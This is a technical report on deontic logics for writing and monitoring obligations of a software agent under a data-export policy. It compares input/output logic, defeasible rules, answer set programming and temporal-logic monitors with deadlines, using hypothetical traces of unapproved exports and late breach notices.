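In 2001 Makinson and van der Torre added constraints to deal with this. Their method finds the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the constraints, and uses only those norms. After a violation, the constraints are usually the facts themselves. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) traces this choice to Hansson's idea that the input is settled: nobody can undo what has happened, and a duty must be possible to fulfil.

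On trace C at 10:30 the constraint is e. We drop the ban because its output, ¬e, contradicts this. We keep the other two pairs, but only the reporting rule applies, so the output is n, which is the right duty. At 11:30 the input is e and ¬n, and we add a fourth pair, (e ∧ ¬n, u), for the last rule. The ban and the reporting rule both conflict with the facts, so we drop them and the output is u, again the right duty.

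The output does not show which rules were broken. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, notes that in Chisholm's example a duty the agent has violated may still be in force, but the output does not include it. *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) makes the related criticism that the standard method removes the primary obligation. A monitor for trace C can recover the missing information from the simplest version of the logic. At 11:30 three pairs apply, with the duties ¬e, n and u, and the log contradicts the first two. The monitor should check the duties one by one, because joining them would bring back the oddity.

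The encryption clause, written as the pair (e, c) for "given an export, the file ought to be encrypted", doesn't follow from the ban, so it isn't redundant as the corresponding SDL formula was. After an export, the constrained output is c and includes no duty to export. Ross's paradox remains, because the output still includes "send the notice or delete the log".

Steen also wrote rio, an open-source program that computes these outputs. Most earlier work tested whether a given duty follows from the norms and the facts. Steen argues that an agent in a new situation needs the full list of its duties, since otherwise it has to guess which ones to check and may miss an important one. That list is infinite, because it includes every logical consequence, so rio returns a finite set of formulas from which the rest follow. When Steen ran rio on Chisholm's example, it confirmed that the man who doesn't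 go ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming, and it rejected a duty not to help them.

For a larger test, Steen used seven facts and nine norms to encode a dispute between Germany's constitutional court and the Court of Justice of the European Union about a bond-buying programme. Without constraints, the output was a contradiction. With constraints, rio found three maximal sets of norms. One matched the European court's position, and the other two matched the German court's. Some duties appeared in the output of all three sets.

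The constraints make it harder to compute which duties follow. Without them, deciding whether a duty follows is coNP-complete, as is checking whether a propositional formula is always true, which modern solvers often do quickly. Adding the constraints moves the problem up a level in the polynomial hierarchy, so a program would still face a hard search even if a solver answered each propositional question instantly. Steen's basic procedure may have to check every subset of the norms, which is over a billion subsets for 30 norms. It tries the whole set first, so it runs quickly when there are no violations or conflicts.

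The program is a prototype and handles only propositional rules. It cannot represent time or individual records, so a designer would have to update the facts from a clock and, for trace E, introduce separate symbols for the two exports. The DAPRECO knowledge base uses a richer variant of the logic to encode much of the GDPR.

### Obligations with dates

On trace C the duty to stay silent and the duty to report never apply at the same moment, so another option is to put times into the formulas. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in a survey chapter on deontic logic, distinguish the time at which an obligation holds from the time it is about. At 9:59 the agent has a duty not to export at 10:00 and a duty not to send a notice during the following hour. At 10:30 it has a duty to have sent a notice by 11:00. These statements are compatible in the same way as "the shop is open at noon" and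 "the shop is closed at midnight".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a system of this kind by Daniel Rönnedal, which combines dates with the dyadic operator. Deontic detachment works as long as the agent can still obey the ban. Factual detachment works only when the condition is about the past or present, or is no longer avoidable. An agent that has only planned an export at 9:50 therefore has no duty to send a notice and still ought to cancel the export. This avoids the objection to Carmo and Jones's actual obligations.

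Dates also preserve the record of violations. "At 9:59 the agent ought not to export at 10:00" is true at 9:59 and stays true at 11:30. Together with the logged export, it expresses the breach of rule 1, and a similar pair of statements expresses the missed deadline. In Rönnedal's system, a reporting rule in force at 9:59 does not automatically remain in force at 10:00, so the specification has to state that the rule persists. Otherwise, the duty to report can't be derived after the export.

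The method requires the violation to come before the duty that responds to it. The rules about customer records and a warning label in the shared folder have no such order. The encyclopedia proves that the equivalent rules about a dog and a warning sign are inconsistent in many systems with dates. Writing out the times doesn't help, because every formula gets the same time. A designer could turn the states into events and require the agent to attach a label whenever it puts records in the folder, but that rule wouldn't cover records already there when the agent started work.

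Dates also fail when the response has to come before the violation, as in Chisholm's original example, where the man has to tell his neighbours before he would set off. Suppose a company requires any agent that is going to export records without approval to warn the security officer ten minutes earlier, and an agent exports records at 10:00. At 9:50 the export isn't settled, so the agent's duty is not to export, and no duty to warn follows. At 10:00 the export is settled, but it is too late for a warning, so the duty to warn never comes into force on any trace. McNamara and Prakken explain that Carmo and Jones let decisions count as settling things to handle such cases, and that this also exposed them to the objection about changing one's mind.

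### Choosing between them

Programmers might prefer a logic of actions, and John-Jules Meyer proposed one in 1988. In Meyer's logic, an action is forbidden if performing it leads to a state of violation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes the reporting rule redundant because it follows from the ban. If we add the plausible principle that no one is obliged both to do something and not to do it, we can prove that no possible action is forbidden.

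For the export rules alone, dates are enough, because the notice always comes after the export. If the specification also contains rules like the one about the folder, constrained input/output logic is probably the most practical place to start. Its rules are easy to write, and rio lists the duties in force, although a separate program has to keep track of violations. Ranked worlds suit a small set of facts where the company is willing to say which outcomes are worse. Carmo and Jones's logic does best on their own checklist, but the checklist has no test for irrelevant duties. Anyone using the checklist should add a test that, after an export, nothing follows about acts the rules don't mention.

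| Check | Ranked worlds | Carmo and Jones | Constrained input/output logic | Dated obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the response comes later |
| No redundant sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works without time | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditionals have one form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actual duties | Only as O(n/e) | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the export is settled |
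| Ideal duties | Yes | Yes | With a separate query that leaves out the export | Yes, for times before the export |
| Violations expressible | Yes | Yes | Not in the output | Yes |
| No pragmatic oddity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Form independent of other rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No irrelevant duties (added test) | Yes | No, in the versions Kjos-Hanssen analysed | Yes | Yes |
| Computational cost | Table doubles with each fact; small models limit proof search | Decidable in a 2013 version | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | – |
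| Tools | Proof method with countermodels; translation into higher-order logic | Lean proofs about the conditions | rio, a prototype | Rules for constructing proofs by hand |

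## Writing exceptions, permissions and conflicting rules

So far we have avoided rule 4, which says that approval permits export, by letting e stand for an export without approval. This works for a single exception, but real policies have more. A court may order the company to hand over records that rule 1 forbids the agent to export. A nightly backup copies the customer table to another server, which is an export if we read the rule literally. If we put every exception into the definition of e, the definition becomes a second policy that no program can inspect.

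The alternative is to write the ban as a general rule that other rules can defeat. From here on, *e* stands for any export of customer records, and *a* stands for somebody having approved it.

### Weak and strong permission

No trace can violate rule 4, because an agent with approval may either export the records or leave them alone. Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018) note in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* that permissive norms in general cannot be violated. Rule 4 only lifts the ban, so testing it requires two traces that differ only in the approval. Traces C and D are such a pair. In both, the agent exports records at 10:00 and sends no notice, but only C contains violations.

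An act is weakly permitted if no rule in force forbids it, and strongly permitted if a rule explicitly allows it. In SDL, P means only weak permission. An agent has a weak permission to read the help pages if nobody has written a rule about them, and a strong permission to export records once it has approval.

Adding a ban automatically removes a weak permission, but a strong permission can remain as an exception to the ban. For this reason, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) argue in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* that a strong permission makes sense even when there is no ban yet for it to override.

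### Rules that other rules can defeat

Donald Nute developed defeasible logic in the 1980s for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo later adapted it to norms. It has three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule has no exceptions, such as "an encrypted export is an export".
- A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, gives its conclusion unless a contrary rule defeats it. The subscript in ⇒O or ⇒P shows whether the conclusion is an obligation or a permission.
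- A defeater, written with ⤳, can block a conclusion but never supports one.

A superiority relation, written r4 > r1, records which of two conflicting rules is stronger.

To derive that q is obligatory, we need an obligation rule for q whose conditions hold. Every rule for ¬q must also either have a condition that fails or be overridden by a stronger rule for q. Only an obligation rule can override a permission or a defeater. To derive a permission for q, we need a permissive rule for q, and only obligation rules for ¬q can oppose it. Two permissions never conflict, since an agent may be free both to act and not to act. If two obligation rules conflict and neither is stronger, neither conclusion follows.

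Governatori and Rotolo also introduced the repair operator ⊗. The formula p ⊗ q means that p is obligatory and that, if the agent violates p, q becomes obligatory. Governatori and colleagues illustrate it with section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which forbids credit activities without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. They write the ban and the penalty as a single rule joined by ⊗, and the licence as a permissive rule that is stronger than the ban.

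The export policy has the same shape:

| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | ⇒O ¬e ⊗ n | Do not export records; if you do, send a notice in time |
| r2 | ¬e ⇒O ¬n | If there has been no export, do not send a notice |
| r3 | a ⇒O ¬n | If the export has approval, do not send a notice |
| r4 | a ⇒P e | Approval permits export |
| r5 | On, ¬n ⇒O u | If a notice was due and the agent missed the deadline, it must suspend its access |

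The only priority is r4 > r1. We need r3 because e no longer refers to approval, so r2 doesn't cover false alarms about approved exports.

Writing r4 as an obligation rule, a ⇒O e, would also oppose the ban, but if that rule prevailed, an agent with approval would have to export the records. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a sign that permits U-turns at traffic lights. Encoding the sign this way would oblige drivers to turn round. The defeater a ⤳ e would lift the ban without creating an obligation, but the permissive rule also creates a permission that other rules can refer to.

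### The rules on four traces

The facts come from the log. On trace A they are ¬e and ¬n:

1. r1 applies, and r4, the only rule for e, doesn't, so the agent has a duty not to export.
2. The agent has fulfilled this duty, so r1 goes no further and there is no duty to send a notice.
3. r2 applies and nothing opposes it, so there is a duty not to send a notice, which the agent has also fulfilled.

On trace B at 10:40 the facts are e and n:

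1. The duty not to export follows as before, but now the agent has violated it.
2. r1 therefore moves on to n. Neither r2 nor r3 applies, so the agent has a duty to send a notice.
3. The agent has sent it. r5 needs ¬n, so there is no duty to suspend access.

On trace C the only fact at 10:30 is e:

1. The agent has violated the ban and has a duty to send a notice, which it can still fulfil.
2. At 11:00 the deadline passes and the log adds ¬n. The duty to send a notice still follows from r1, but the agent has now violated it.
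3. r5 applies, so the agent must suspend its access.

On trace D the facts are a, e and ¬n:

1. r4 applies and is stronger than r1, so the export is strongly permitted.
2. r1 cannot beat r4, so there is no duty not to export.
3. Without that duty there is no violation to repair, and r1 never reaches n. r3 gives a duty not to send a notice, which the agent has fulfilled.

On trace C at 11:30, the derived duties are ¬e, n and u. Comparing them with the log shows that the agent has broken the first two. Constrained input/output logic gave only u and needed a separate query to find the violations.

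Every duty in this logic is a single statement or its negation. The logic therefore cannot join ¬e and n into one duty, so the pragmatic oddity cannot arise, and it cannot weaken "send the notice" to "send the notice or delete the log". But the language has no "or", so a policy that allows a copy to Frankfurt or Dublin needs two permissive rules or a ranked permission f ⊙ d. The ranked permission allows the Dublin copy only if the permission for Frankfurt fails, for example because a stronger rule forbids the Frankfurt copy.

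The derivation on trace A depends on the log including ¬e, the fact that there has been no export. In the 2012 system, a duty counts as violated when the facts don't include its fulfilment, which is reasonable for an unpaid invoice. But if the set of facts is empty, ¬e is missing, so r1 moves on to n and an agent that has done nothing has a duty to report an export. The program that prepares the facts must therefore add ¬e until an export happens. r5 is a separate rule because of the same convention about missing facts. If r1 were ¬e ⊗ n ⊗ u, the agent would have to suspend its access at 10:01, as soon as the log contained an export and no notice.

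Governatori and colleagues show that the time needed to find all the duties and permissions in this logic grows linearly with the size of the rule set. Unlike Steen's procedure for constrained input/output logic, their algorithm never tries combinations of rules. Each time it reaches a conclusion, it deletes conditions that hold, drops rules that can no longer apply and shortens the ⊗ chains, and it stops when nothing changes.

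*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* cites a working implementation that Governatori published in 2024. It runs the rules through an answer set program. SPINdle, an older Java program, also computes the conclusions of defeasible rules, including rules with modal operators such as O.

### When a repair counts as compliance

Choosing ⊗ commits the company to a view about trace B. In Governatori and colleagues' reading, an agent that breaks p and then does q has complied with p ⊗ q, though to a lower degree than if it had done p. They contrast this with writing p and q as two separate rules. Suppose a customer must pay within seven days, or else with 5% interest, or else with 10% interest, and pays with 10%. The customer has complied if the contract is one ⊗ rule, but has broken two rules if it is written as three separate ones.

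This seems right for late payment, where the contract sets a price for the delay. It is harder to accept for the credit act, where the formula counts a lender as compliant if it operates without a licence and pays the penalty. For customer records, the company has to decide whether a prompt notice makes up for a prohibited export. If it doesn't, the reporting duty should be a separate rule, O¬e, e ⇒O n, which applies when there is a violation but doesn't excuse it. Without the condition O¬e, the rule would also apply on trace D, where it would tie with r3, and the agent would no longer have a duty not to send a notice about an approved export.

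A repair is also different from a permission. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, invents a privacy act with three sections:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it is a defence.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

An organisation collects personal and medical information without a court order, then destroys the personal information unseen. This excuses collecting the personal information, but the organisation never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information remains a violation. Our agent could be in the same position if permission to export customer records also covered the attached support chats. On trace B, the notice excuses exporting the records, but exporting any chats with them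 is still a breach. A checker that stored only "compliant" or "not compliant" would miss that breach, because it would treat an excused export like a permitted one. Governatori devised the organisation example as an argument against temporal logic, and also gave ⊗ a temporal version.

### Two other ways to write exceptions

Answer set programming is a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of conclusions that are consistent with all the rules. Each set describes a possible world. The language has two negations: "-p" means that p is provably false, and "not p" means only that we cannot prove p. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* uses both to write a duty as a constraint, which rejects any world that doesn't fulfil it. In this encoding, the ban and the two notice rules for our agent are:

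- `e :- not -e, not e.`
- `:- e, not n.`
- `:- -e, not -n.`

If the program can prove neither e nor -e, the first line makes e follow from the absence of e, so no consistent world exists. A world must therefore contain -e unless the log contains e, in which case the line has no effect. When the log contains an export, the remaining lines allow only worlds with a notice. The paper gets the corresponding answer for Chisholm's example, that Jones doesn't go and doesn't tell his neighbours.

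The encoding also avoids having to choose between putting O in front of a whole conditional and putting it in front of the second half, since both become the same line. But it cannot represent a violated duty. If the log on trace C also shows that the agent sent no notice, the second line rejects every world and the program has no answer. We could make that line switch off in this case too, but then the program would accept C just as it accepts B.

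The paper's remedy is to name each exception, so that the name appears in the answer. In its example of a borrowed car, returning the car late because of illness produces the flag `fail_to_return_by_noon`. The program lists the excuses that can set a flag, and a late return without a listed excuse leaves no possible world. Ordinary constraints have the same problem, because they don't cover what happens after a breach. For an audit trail, it is safer to let the breach itself set the flag.

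*A logic for default deontic reasoning* gives each norm a condition, a conclusion and a list of constraints that can block it. It uses credulous consequence, meaning that a duty follows if it belongs to at least one maximal consistent set of duties. In the Chisholm example, a manager ought to review a budget, and ought not to submit it if she hasn't reviewed it. The system also requires a duty to be consistent with the facts assumed in its proof. We can then prove the duty to review when we assume nothing, and the duty not to submit when we assume that she hasn't reviewed. A derivation that joins the two fails the system's check, so we can't derive the pragmatic oddity of a combined duty to review the budget and not submit it.

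The systems differ more sharply when two duties conflict. Suppose a court order requires the agent to export some records, written c ⇒O e, and nobody has decided whether it outranks the ban:

| Question | Defeasible deontic logic | Answer set programming | Default deontic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What follows from an unapproved export? | The broken ban and the duty to report, separately | Every possible world contains a notice; the ban has switched off | The duty to report; the ban follows only if we don't assume the export |
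| What follows from the court order and the ban? | Neither duty, so both acts are weakly permitted | Two possible worlds, one with the export and one without | Each duty has a proof, but no proof gives both |
| How does an exception enter? | As a separate rule, usually with a priority | As an extra condition on the ban | As an extra constraint on the ban |

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* illustrates the two worlds with Sartre's dilemma, in which a man ought to join the French resistance and also ought to stay home with his mother.

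*A logic for default deontic reasoning* defends the credulous approach by arguing that a sceptical reasoner would discard too many valid duties. The argument is strong for an agent that should stop when in doubt. A policy engine that refuses any act forbidden by a provable duty would block the disputed export in the default system, but in defeasible deontic logic it would find no prohibition and allow the export. The credulous approach is risky for an agent that checks only whether it ought to export, because it would get a yes without learning that the opposite duty is also provable.

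### How priorities go wrong

Leaving out a priority is the easiest mistake to make. Suppose the operations team adds a rule that permits exports during backups, b ⇒P e, and sets no priority. In defeasible deontic logic an obligation has to beat every permission that opposes it, so a tie is enough to defeat the ban in r1. The ban and the duty to report both lapse during backups. An agent that sends the whole customer table to an outside address during a 2 a.m. backup then violates nothing and doesn't have to report it.

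A tie can also keep a new rule from overriding an old one. Suppose the legal department forbids all exports while a lawsuit is pending but gives its rule no priority over r4. An agent with approval can still export, because the new ban doesn't override the permission.

Traces A to D don't reveal such gaps. If we delete r4 > r1, trace D still contains no violation, because neither the approval nor the ban overrides the other. But the export is then only weakly permitted, so the rule about support chats, which requires a strong permission, no longer applies.

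The default system protects old duties better. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* proves that after adding a norm, any set of duties that was derivable before is still contained in a derivable set. A new rule can therefore create a conflict but cannot make an old duty disappear. However, in the basic system a permission doesn't lift a ban. The designer has to add approval, and every later exception, to the ban's own list of constraints, which makes the exceptions visible in the ban itself.

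Cyclic priorities cause the opposite problem to a tie. The legal department might rank court orders above company policy, while the security team, worried about forged orders, ranks the ban above anything that arrives in a message. Each rule then beats the other, and the logic derives both a duty to export and a duty not to. Governatori and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the facts contain no conflicting duties or permissions and the priorities have no cycle. Their definition of a rule set allows cycles, so the designer has to check for them. Some cycles are hard to spot. With two rules for exporting and two against, four priorities can form a loop in which no two rules outrank each other, and both duties still follow.

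Setting priorities does not address some conflicts, because the logic treats two rules as conflicting only if one concludes q and the other ¬q. If a court order requires the agent to send records by noon and a maintenance rule requires it to keep the database offline until one o'clock, the logic derives both duties without flagging a conflict. The designer has to add a rule making the two acts mutually exclusive. Sartre's dilemma needs the same kind of line in the answer set program.

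A program can easily check for most of these faults. It can search the priorities for cycles and list every pair of rules with opposite conclusions and no ranking between them, so that a person can decide each case. It can also replay a library of traces before and after each policy change and report any duty that has appeared or disappeared. The library needs a trace for each new condition, such as an export to an outside address during a backup.

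It also helps to keep a history of the rules. Akinkunmi and Babalola give every norm an identifier, so a program can name the norm an agent broke and record when each norm was enacted or repealed. The program should judge an export on Monday by Monday's rules, even if someone adds a permission for it on Tuesday.

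## Deciding whether temporal logic is enough

Defeasible rules take work to write, rank and maintain, so a team that already uses linear temporal logic (LTL) may wonder whether it needs them. LTL supports model checking, which searches a system's possible runs for one on which a formula is false. Engineers have used model checking to verify large hardware and software systems, and three of its pioneers received the 2007 Turing Award for it. Governatori suggests that this success is one reason many researchers on software agents and business processes have gone back to writing norms in temporal logic. He designed his privacy act to show what can go wrong with that approach.

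### The privacy act in temporal logic

The act requires a court order for collecting personal information, and excuses an organisation that destroys illegally collected information unread. The excuse doesn't cover medical information collected at the same time. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal. He calls this a "pseudo empirical validation", since only a court or a similar authority could settle the matter.

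Let p mean that the organisation collects personal information, m that it collects medical information, c that a court order is in force, and d that the organisation destroys the personal information unread.

Governatori's translation distinguishes maintenance obligations, which require something to hold at every moment while they are in force, from achievement obligations, which require it at least once in that time. A ban is a maintenance obligation, so "do not collect personal information" becomes G¬p. He follows the usual definition of permission in deontic logic, the absence of a contrary duty, so "the organisation may collect personal information" becomes ¬G¬p. This is equivalent to Fp, which means "the organisation collects personal information at some point".

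This runs into two difficulties. First, when there is a court order, the formulas imply both G¬p and Fp, which contradict each other. Governatori removes the contradiction by adding each exception to the condition of the rule it overrides. Second, the obvious formula for the defence begins "if G¬p and p", a condition that is never true because G¬p includes the present moment. He therefore defines the repair operator ⊗ temporally, so that φ ⊗ ψ is true at a position if φ holds from that position on, or if φ fails at that position or later and ψ holds at the time of the failure or afterwards.

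In the example run there is never a court order, the organisation collects both kinds of information at time 1, and it destroys the personal information at time 2. The four formulas are:

| Formula | Intended meaning | Why it is true on the run |
|---|---|---|
| N1: ¬c → (¬p ⊗ d) | Without an order, do not collect personal information; destroying it unread makes up for a breach | The destruction follows the collection |
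| N2: c → Fp | A court order permits collecting personal information | There is no order |
| N3: G¬p → G¬m | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | G¬p is false, because the organisation did collect personal information |
| N4: Fp → Fm | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | The organisation collects both |

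All four are true at every position, so a checker would pass an organisation that broke the law. N3 fails to capture the medical ban, which was supposed to apply whenever collecting personal information is forbidden. As written, the ban applies only when the organisation never collects any personal information.

The formulas can also be false when an organisation obeys the law. If an organisation obtains a court order and never uses it, N2 is false. If it collects personal information under an order but never collects medical information, N4 is false. Governatori notices that N3 and N4 together make Fp and Fm equivalent, but he considers this harmless for his purpose.

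### Sorting runs with three formulas

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen", so N2 and N4 never had a chance of working. They don't translate the act rule by rule. Instead they write one ordinary LTL formula for each class of run:

| Class | Formula | In words |
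|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(c ∨ (¬c ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬m)) | At every moment there is an order, or the organisation collects nothing |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬c ∧ p) ∧ G((¬c ∧ p) → Fd) ∧ G(¬c → ¬m) | There is at least one illegal collection of personal information, destruction follows each one, and there is no illegal collection of medical information |
| Violating | F(¬c ∧ (m ∨ (p ∧ ¬Fd))) | At some moment without an order, the organisation collects medical information, or collects personal information and never destroys it |

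In the example run, the organisation collects medical information at time 1 without an order, so the third formula is true and the first is false. The first two parts of the second formula are true, but its last part rules out the medical collection, so the formula is false. If the organisation had not collected the medical information, the run would have been weakly compliant. Every run falls into exactly one of the three classes.

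The reply also shows that ⊗ adds nothing to what LTL can express, since φ ⊗ ψ is equivalent to Gφ ∨ F(¬φ ∧ Fψ). If a checker evaluates this formula only at the start of a run, one repaired violation makes it true, whatever happens later. Governatori requires the formula to be true at every position, so later violations must be repaired too.

We can classify the export traces in the same way. In this section *e* again means an export without approval, and *n* means that the agent sends a notice, whether in time or late. For rules 1 and 3 the formulas are:

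- Fully compliant: G¬e
- Weakly compliant: Fe ∧ G(e → F≤60 n)
- Violating: F(e ∧ ¬F≤60 n)

Traces A and D are fully compliant, B and E are weakly compliant, and C is violating. The engineer at the start of the report was therefore right that we can use LTL to distinguish the agents in B and C by checking the ban and the reporting rule separately.

### What is left of the disagreement

Governatori had already conceded much of this. He wrote that his example shows only that "a particular formalisation" fails, and that one could list all the lawful runs and construct formulas from them. He objects that this is useless because people have to work out which norms apply, and which runs break them, before they can write the formulas. Checking the system against formulas derived from its own runs then always succeeds and yields no information.

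The last point applies only if somebody derives the formulas from the system being checked. Alechina and colleagues derived theirs from the act, and the illegal run violated them. Governatori's argument about the legal reasoning is stronger. The act makes collecting medical information depend on *permission* to collect personal information, whereas the LTL formulas make it depend on a court order. To write those formulas, somebody had to work out that a court order is the only source of permission and that destroying the information excuses a breach without permitting it, and the formulas contain only the result of that reasoning.

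This matters when the rules change. Suppose parliament also allows an organisation to collect personal information with the person's consent. In defeasible deontic logic, the drafter adds a permissive rule for p and ranks it above the ban. The section on medical information needs no change, because it refers to the permission. In LTL, the drafter has to replace all six occurrences of c in the three formulas with "c or consent". Adding a rule is also awkward in LTL. For example, the ban on false alarms needs (¬n U e) ∨ G¬n, where ¬n U e means that there is no notice until an unapproved export happens, and including it changes all three export formulas.

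An engineer would avoid the repetition by defining an abbreviation, such as "permitted" for "c or consent". This is probably enough for a policy with a few exceptions. But the abbreviation is then a small set of rules for deriving permissions, which somebody maintains outside the temporal logic. Once exceptions have exceptions of their own, these rules also need priorities. A program could do the translation, since Governatori's method of adding each exception to the rule it overrides is mechanical.

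Permissions are otherwise less of an obstacle than Governatori suggests. He argues that any formalism without them will fail to represent the vast majority of real legal norms. But when we judge a run, a permission only has to appear as a condition in another rule, as approval does in the definition of e. LTL needs an explicit "permitted" only when one rule refers to a permission created by another. Governatori also says the paradox is easy to reproduce in standard deontic logic (SDL). A repaired violation leaves a situation that is still legal, if not ideal, and SDL treats as permitted whatever holds in at least one legal situation. His example therefore counts more against that definition of permission than against temporal logic.

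LTL can express grades of compliance, but doing so is laborious because each level needs its own formula. The late-payment contract would need one for 5% interest and another for 10%. The three classes also apply to the run as a whole, so they don't show which rule the agent broke. A designer who needs to know can classify the run separately for each rule.

Alechina and colleagues have the stronger argument about which sets of runs LTL can define. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, note that LTL is as expressive as first-order logic on finite traces. Their logic, LDLf, adds regular expressions and is no harder to compute with. Most policies about the order of events can be expressed within these limits.

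### Monitoring an agent that is still running

A classification of finished runs doesn't help an agent, or the person supervising it, at 10:30. At that point traces B and C are still identical, and the question is what has gone wrong so far and what can still go right. De Giacomo and colleagues use four monitoring states, which come from earlier work on checking programs as they run:

- Temporarily satisfied: the formula is true so far but could become false.
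- Temporarily violated: it is false so far but could become true.
- Permanently satisfied: it is true whatever happens next.
- Permanently violated: it is false whatever happens next.

To build the monitor, they translate the formula into a finite automaton and label each of its states by looking at which other states are reachable from it. For the export rules, this gives:

| Formula | Every trace at 9:45 | B and C at 10:30 | B at 10:45 | C at 11:15 |
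|---|---|---|---|---|
| G¬e | Temporarily satisfied | Permanently violated | Permanently violated | Permanently violated |
| G(e → F n) | Temporarily satisfied | Temporarily violated | Temporarily satisfied | Temporarily violated |
| G(e → F≤60 n) | Temporarily satisfied | Temporarily violated | Temporarily satisfied | Permanently violated |

After one unapproved export, the monitor for the ban can never change its verdict, so the verdict is the same for B and C, and further exports don't affect it. By contrast, the monitor for the reporting rule without a deadline never reports a permanent violation while the agent is running, because on trace C the agent could still send its notice next year. Only the timed version reports the missed deadline. LTL has no clock, but if the log has one entry per minute, F≤60 n can be written as a long LTL formula about the next 60 entries.

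De Giacomo and colleagues count a temporary violation as a failure when the trace ends. If a company shut the agent down at 10:30, it would therefore record a breach of the reporting rule, even though the agent still had half an hour to report. The designer has to decide whether someone else then takes over the duty.

The same authors also run a monitor for all the rules joined together, which can list the actions that would currently make compliance impossible. Before a violation, this list amounts to the agent's prohibitions. After a permanent violation, the list is useless because every continuation fails, so it includes every action. An agent on trace C that consulted this monitor at 10:30 would find every action forbidden, including sending the notice.

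The joint monitor is still worth having because it finds conflicts early. In the paper's example, a customer who pays for a booking must eventually get a ticket, and a customer who cancels must not get one. If a customer pays and then cancels, each rule can still be satisfied by itself, but the two cannot be satisfied together, and the joint monitor reports this immediately. The designer can add a formula that gives one rule priority, for instance one requiring the ban on issuing a ticket to hold after a cancellation.

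To handle duties that follow a violation, De Giacomo and colleagues use metaconstraints, which are formulas that refer to the monitoring state of another formula. The basic pattern is "if φ is permanently violated, then ψ". An earlier report, *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014), points out that ψ can satisfy this pattern even if it happened before the violation. In its example, a customer must pay a supplement after cancelling a closed order, but a supplement paid before the cancellation would count. Similarly, a false alarm at 9:00 would excuse our agent from reporting an export at 10:00. The 2020 version requires ψ to hold after the violation. Its monitor is temporarily satisfied until φ fails, and from then on its state follows that of ψ.

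The compensation pattern suits a breach that can happen only once. If the agent exports records at 10:00, sends a notice at 10:40 and exports more records at 14:00, the second export creates no duty to report. The first export had already permanently violated the ban, and the notice had permanently satisfied the compensation formula. A rule that can be broken repeatedly needs a formula that applies to each export, such as G(e → F≤60 n).

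### Duties in force and duties with deadlines

A monitoring state describes a formula rather than a duty, so the designer still has to interpret "temporarily violated" as "the agent must act". *Modelling and Monitoring Interdependent Expectations* (Cranefield, Winikoff and Vasconcelos, 2011) builds this interpretation into the logic. It extends LTL with rules that create an expectation whenever a condition becomes true, and with operators for an expectation that is in force (Exp), fulfilled (Fulf) or violated (Viol). With one log entry a minute, the reporting rule creates the expectation F≤60 n at 10:00. The method rewrites each expectation as time passes, so by 10:30 on trace C this one has become F≤30 n. At 11:00 Viol becomes true.

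Because these operators depend only on the past and present, one rule can refer to the violation of another. In the paper's library example, failing to return a book creates the expectation of a fine. Our agent's duty to suspend its access after a missed deadline has the same form. The logic has a model checker, which has been tested on small traces. Its expectations don't yet record which agent is responsible, which matters as soon as one agent exports the records and another has to report the export.

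*Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) builds the deadline into the obligation itself. Its operator O(ρ ≤ δ) means that ρ must come about before the deadline δ, which is an event, not a clock time. For the reporting rule, δ would be "60 minutes have passed since the export", which a timer writes into the log. Cranefield and colleagues point out that fulfilling this obligation is equivalent to satisfying the ordinary temporal formula ¬δ U (ρ ∧ ¬δ), which means that the agent achieves ρ before δ occurs.

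Dignum, Broersen and colleagues (2005), in *Meeting the Deadline*, go through the choices that such an operator hides. Several of them apply to the breach notice:

- Does the duty survive the deadline? There is no point in submitting a conference paper late, but someone who misses the date for paying a traffic fine still owes it. A late breach notice is more like the fine, so the agent on trace C should still send one after 11:00.
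- Who has to act? In their example, a co-author tired of waiting writes the introduction that somebody else had promised. If the security officer finds the export and files the notice herself, the company has to decide whether the agent has done its duty.
- What if the deadline never comes? An agent told to report "before the end of the session" might run in a session that nobody closes. One can treat the duty as empty, treat it as impossible, or require the agent to report at some point anyway.

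The marker Viol(a) means "agent a is in violation". It is Anderson's flag with the agent's name attached. Under the simple definition, an obligation is true if, on every possible future, reaching the deadline without ρ brings about Viol(a). This definition creates too many obligations. An agent that is certain to send a status message before noon never reaches noon without having sent it, so it automatically has an obligation to send one.

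Their improved definition requires the deadline to occur and allows no violation before it. If the agent achieves ρ in time, it is free of violation ever after, and if it doesn't, Viol(a) holds from the deadline on. This removes the spurious duties, but the definition also requires Viol(a) to be false when a new obligation starts, so an agent that misses one deadline can never have another. On trace C, the agent could then have no deadline for suspending its access.

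Dignum and colleagues recognise that permanent violations fit badly with sanctions that let an agent redeem itself, and that one marker per agent is too coarse. For example, rent falls due every month, and the duty for June is separate from the duty for May. They suggest giving each obligation an identifier, but obligations with unrelated identifiers no longer conflict. If one rule requires somebody to pay a conference fee and a later budget rule forbids paying any, the two rules would be consistent in the logic.

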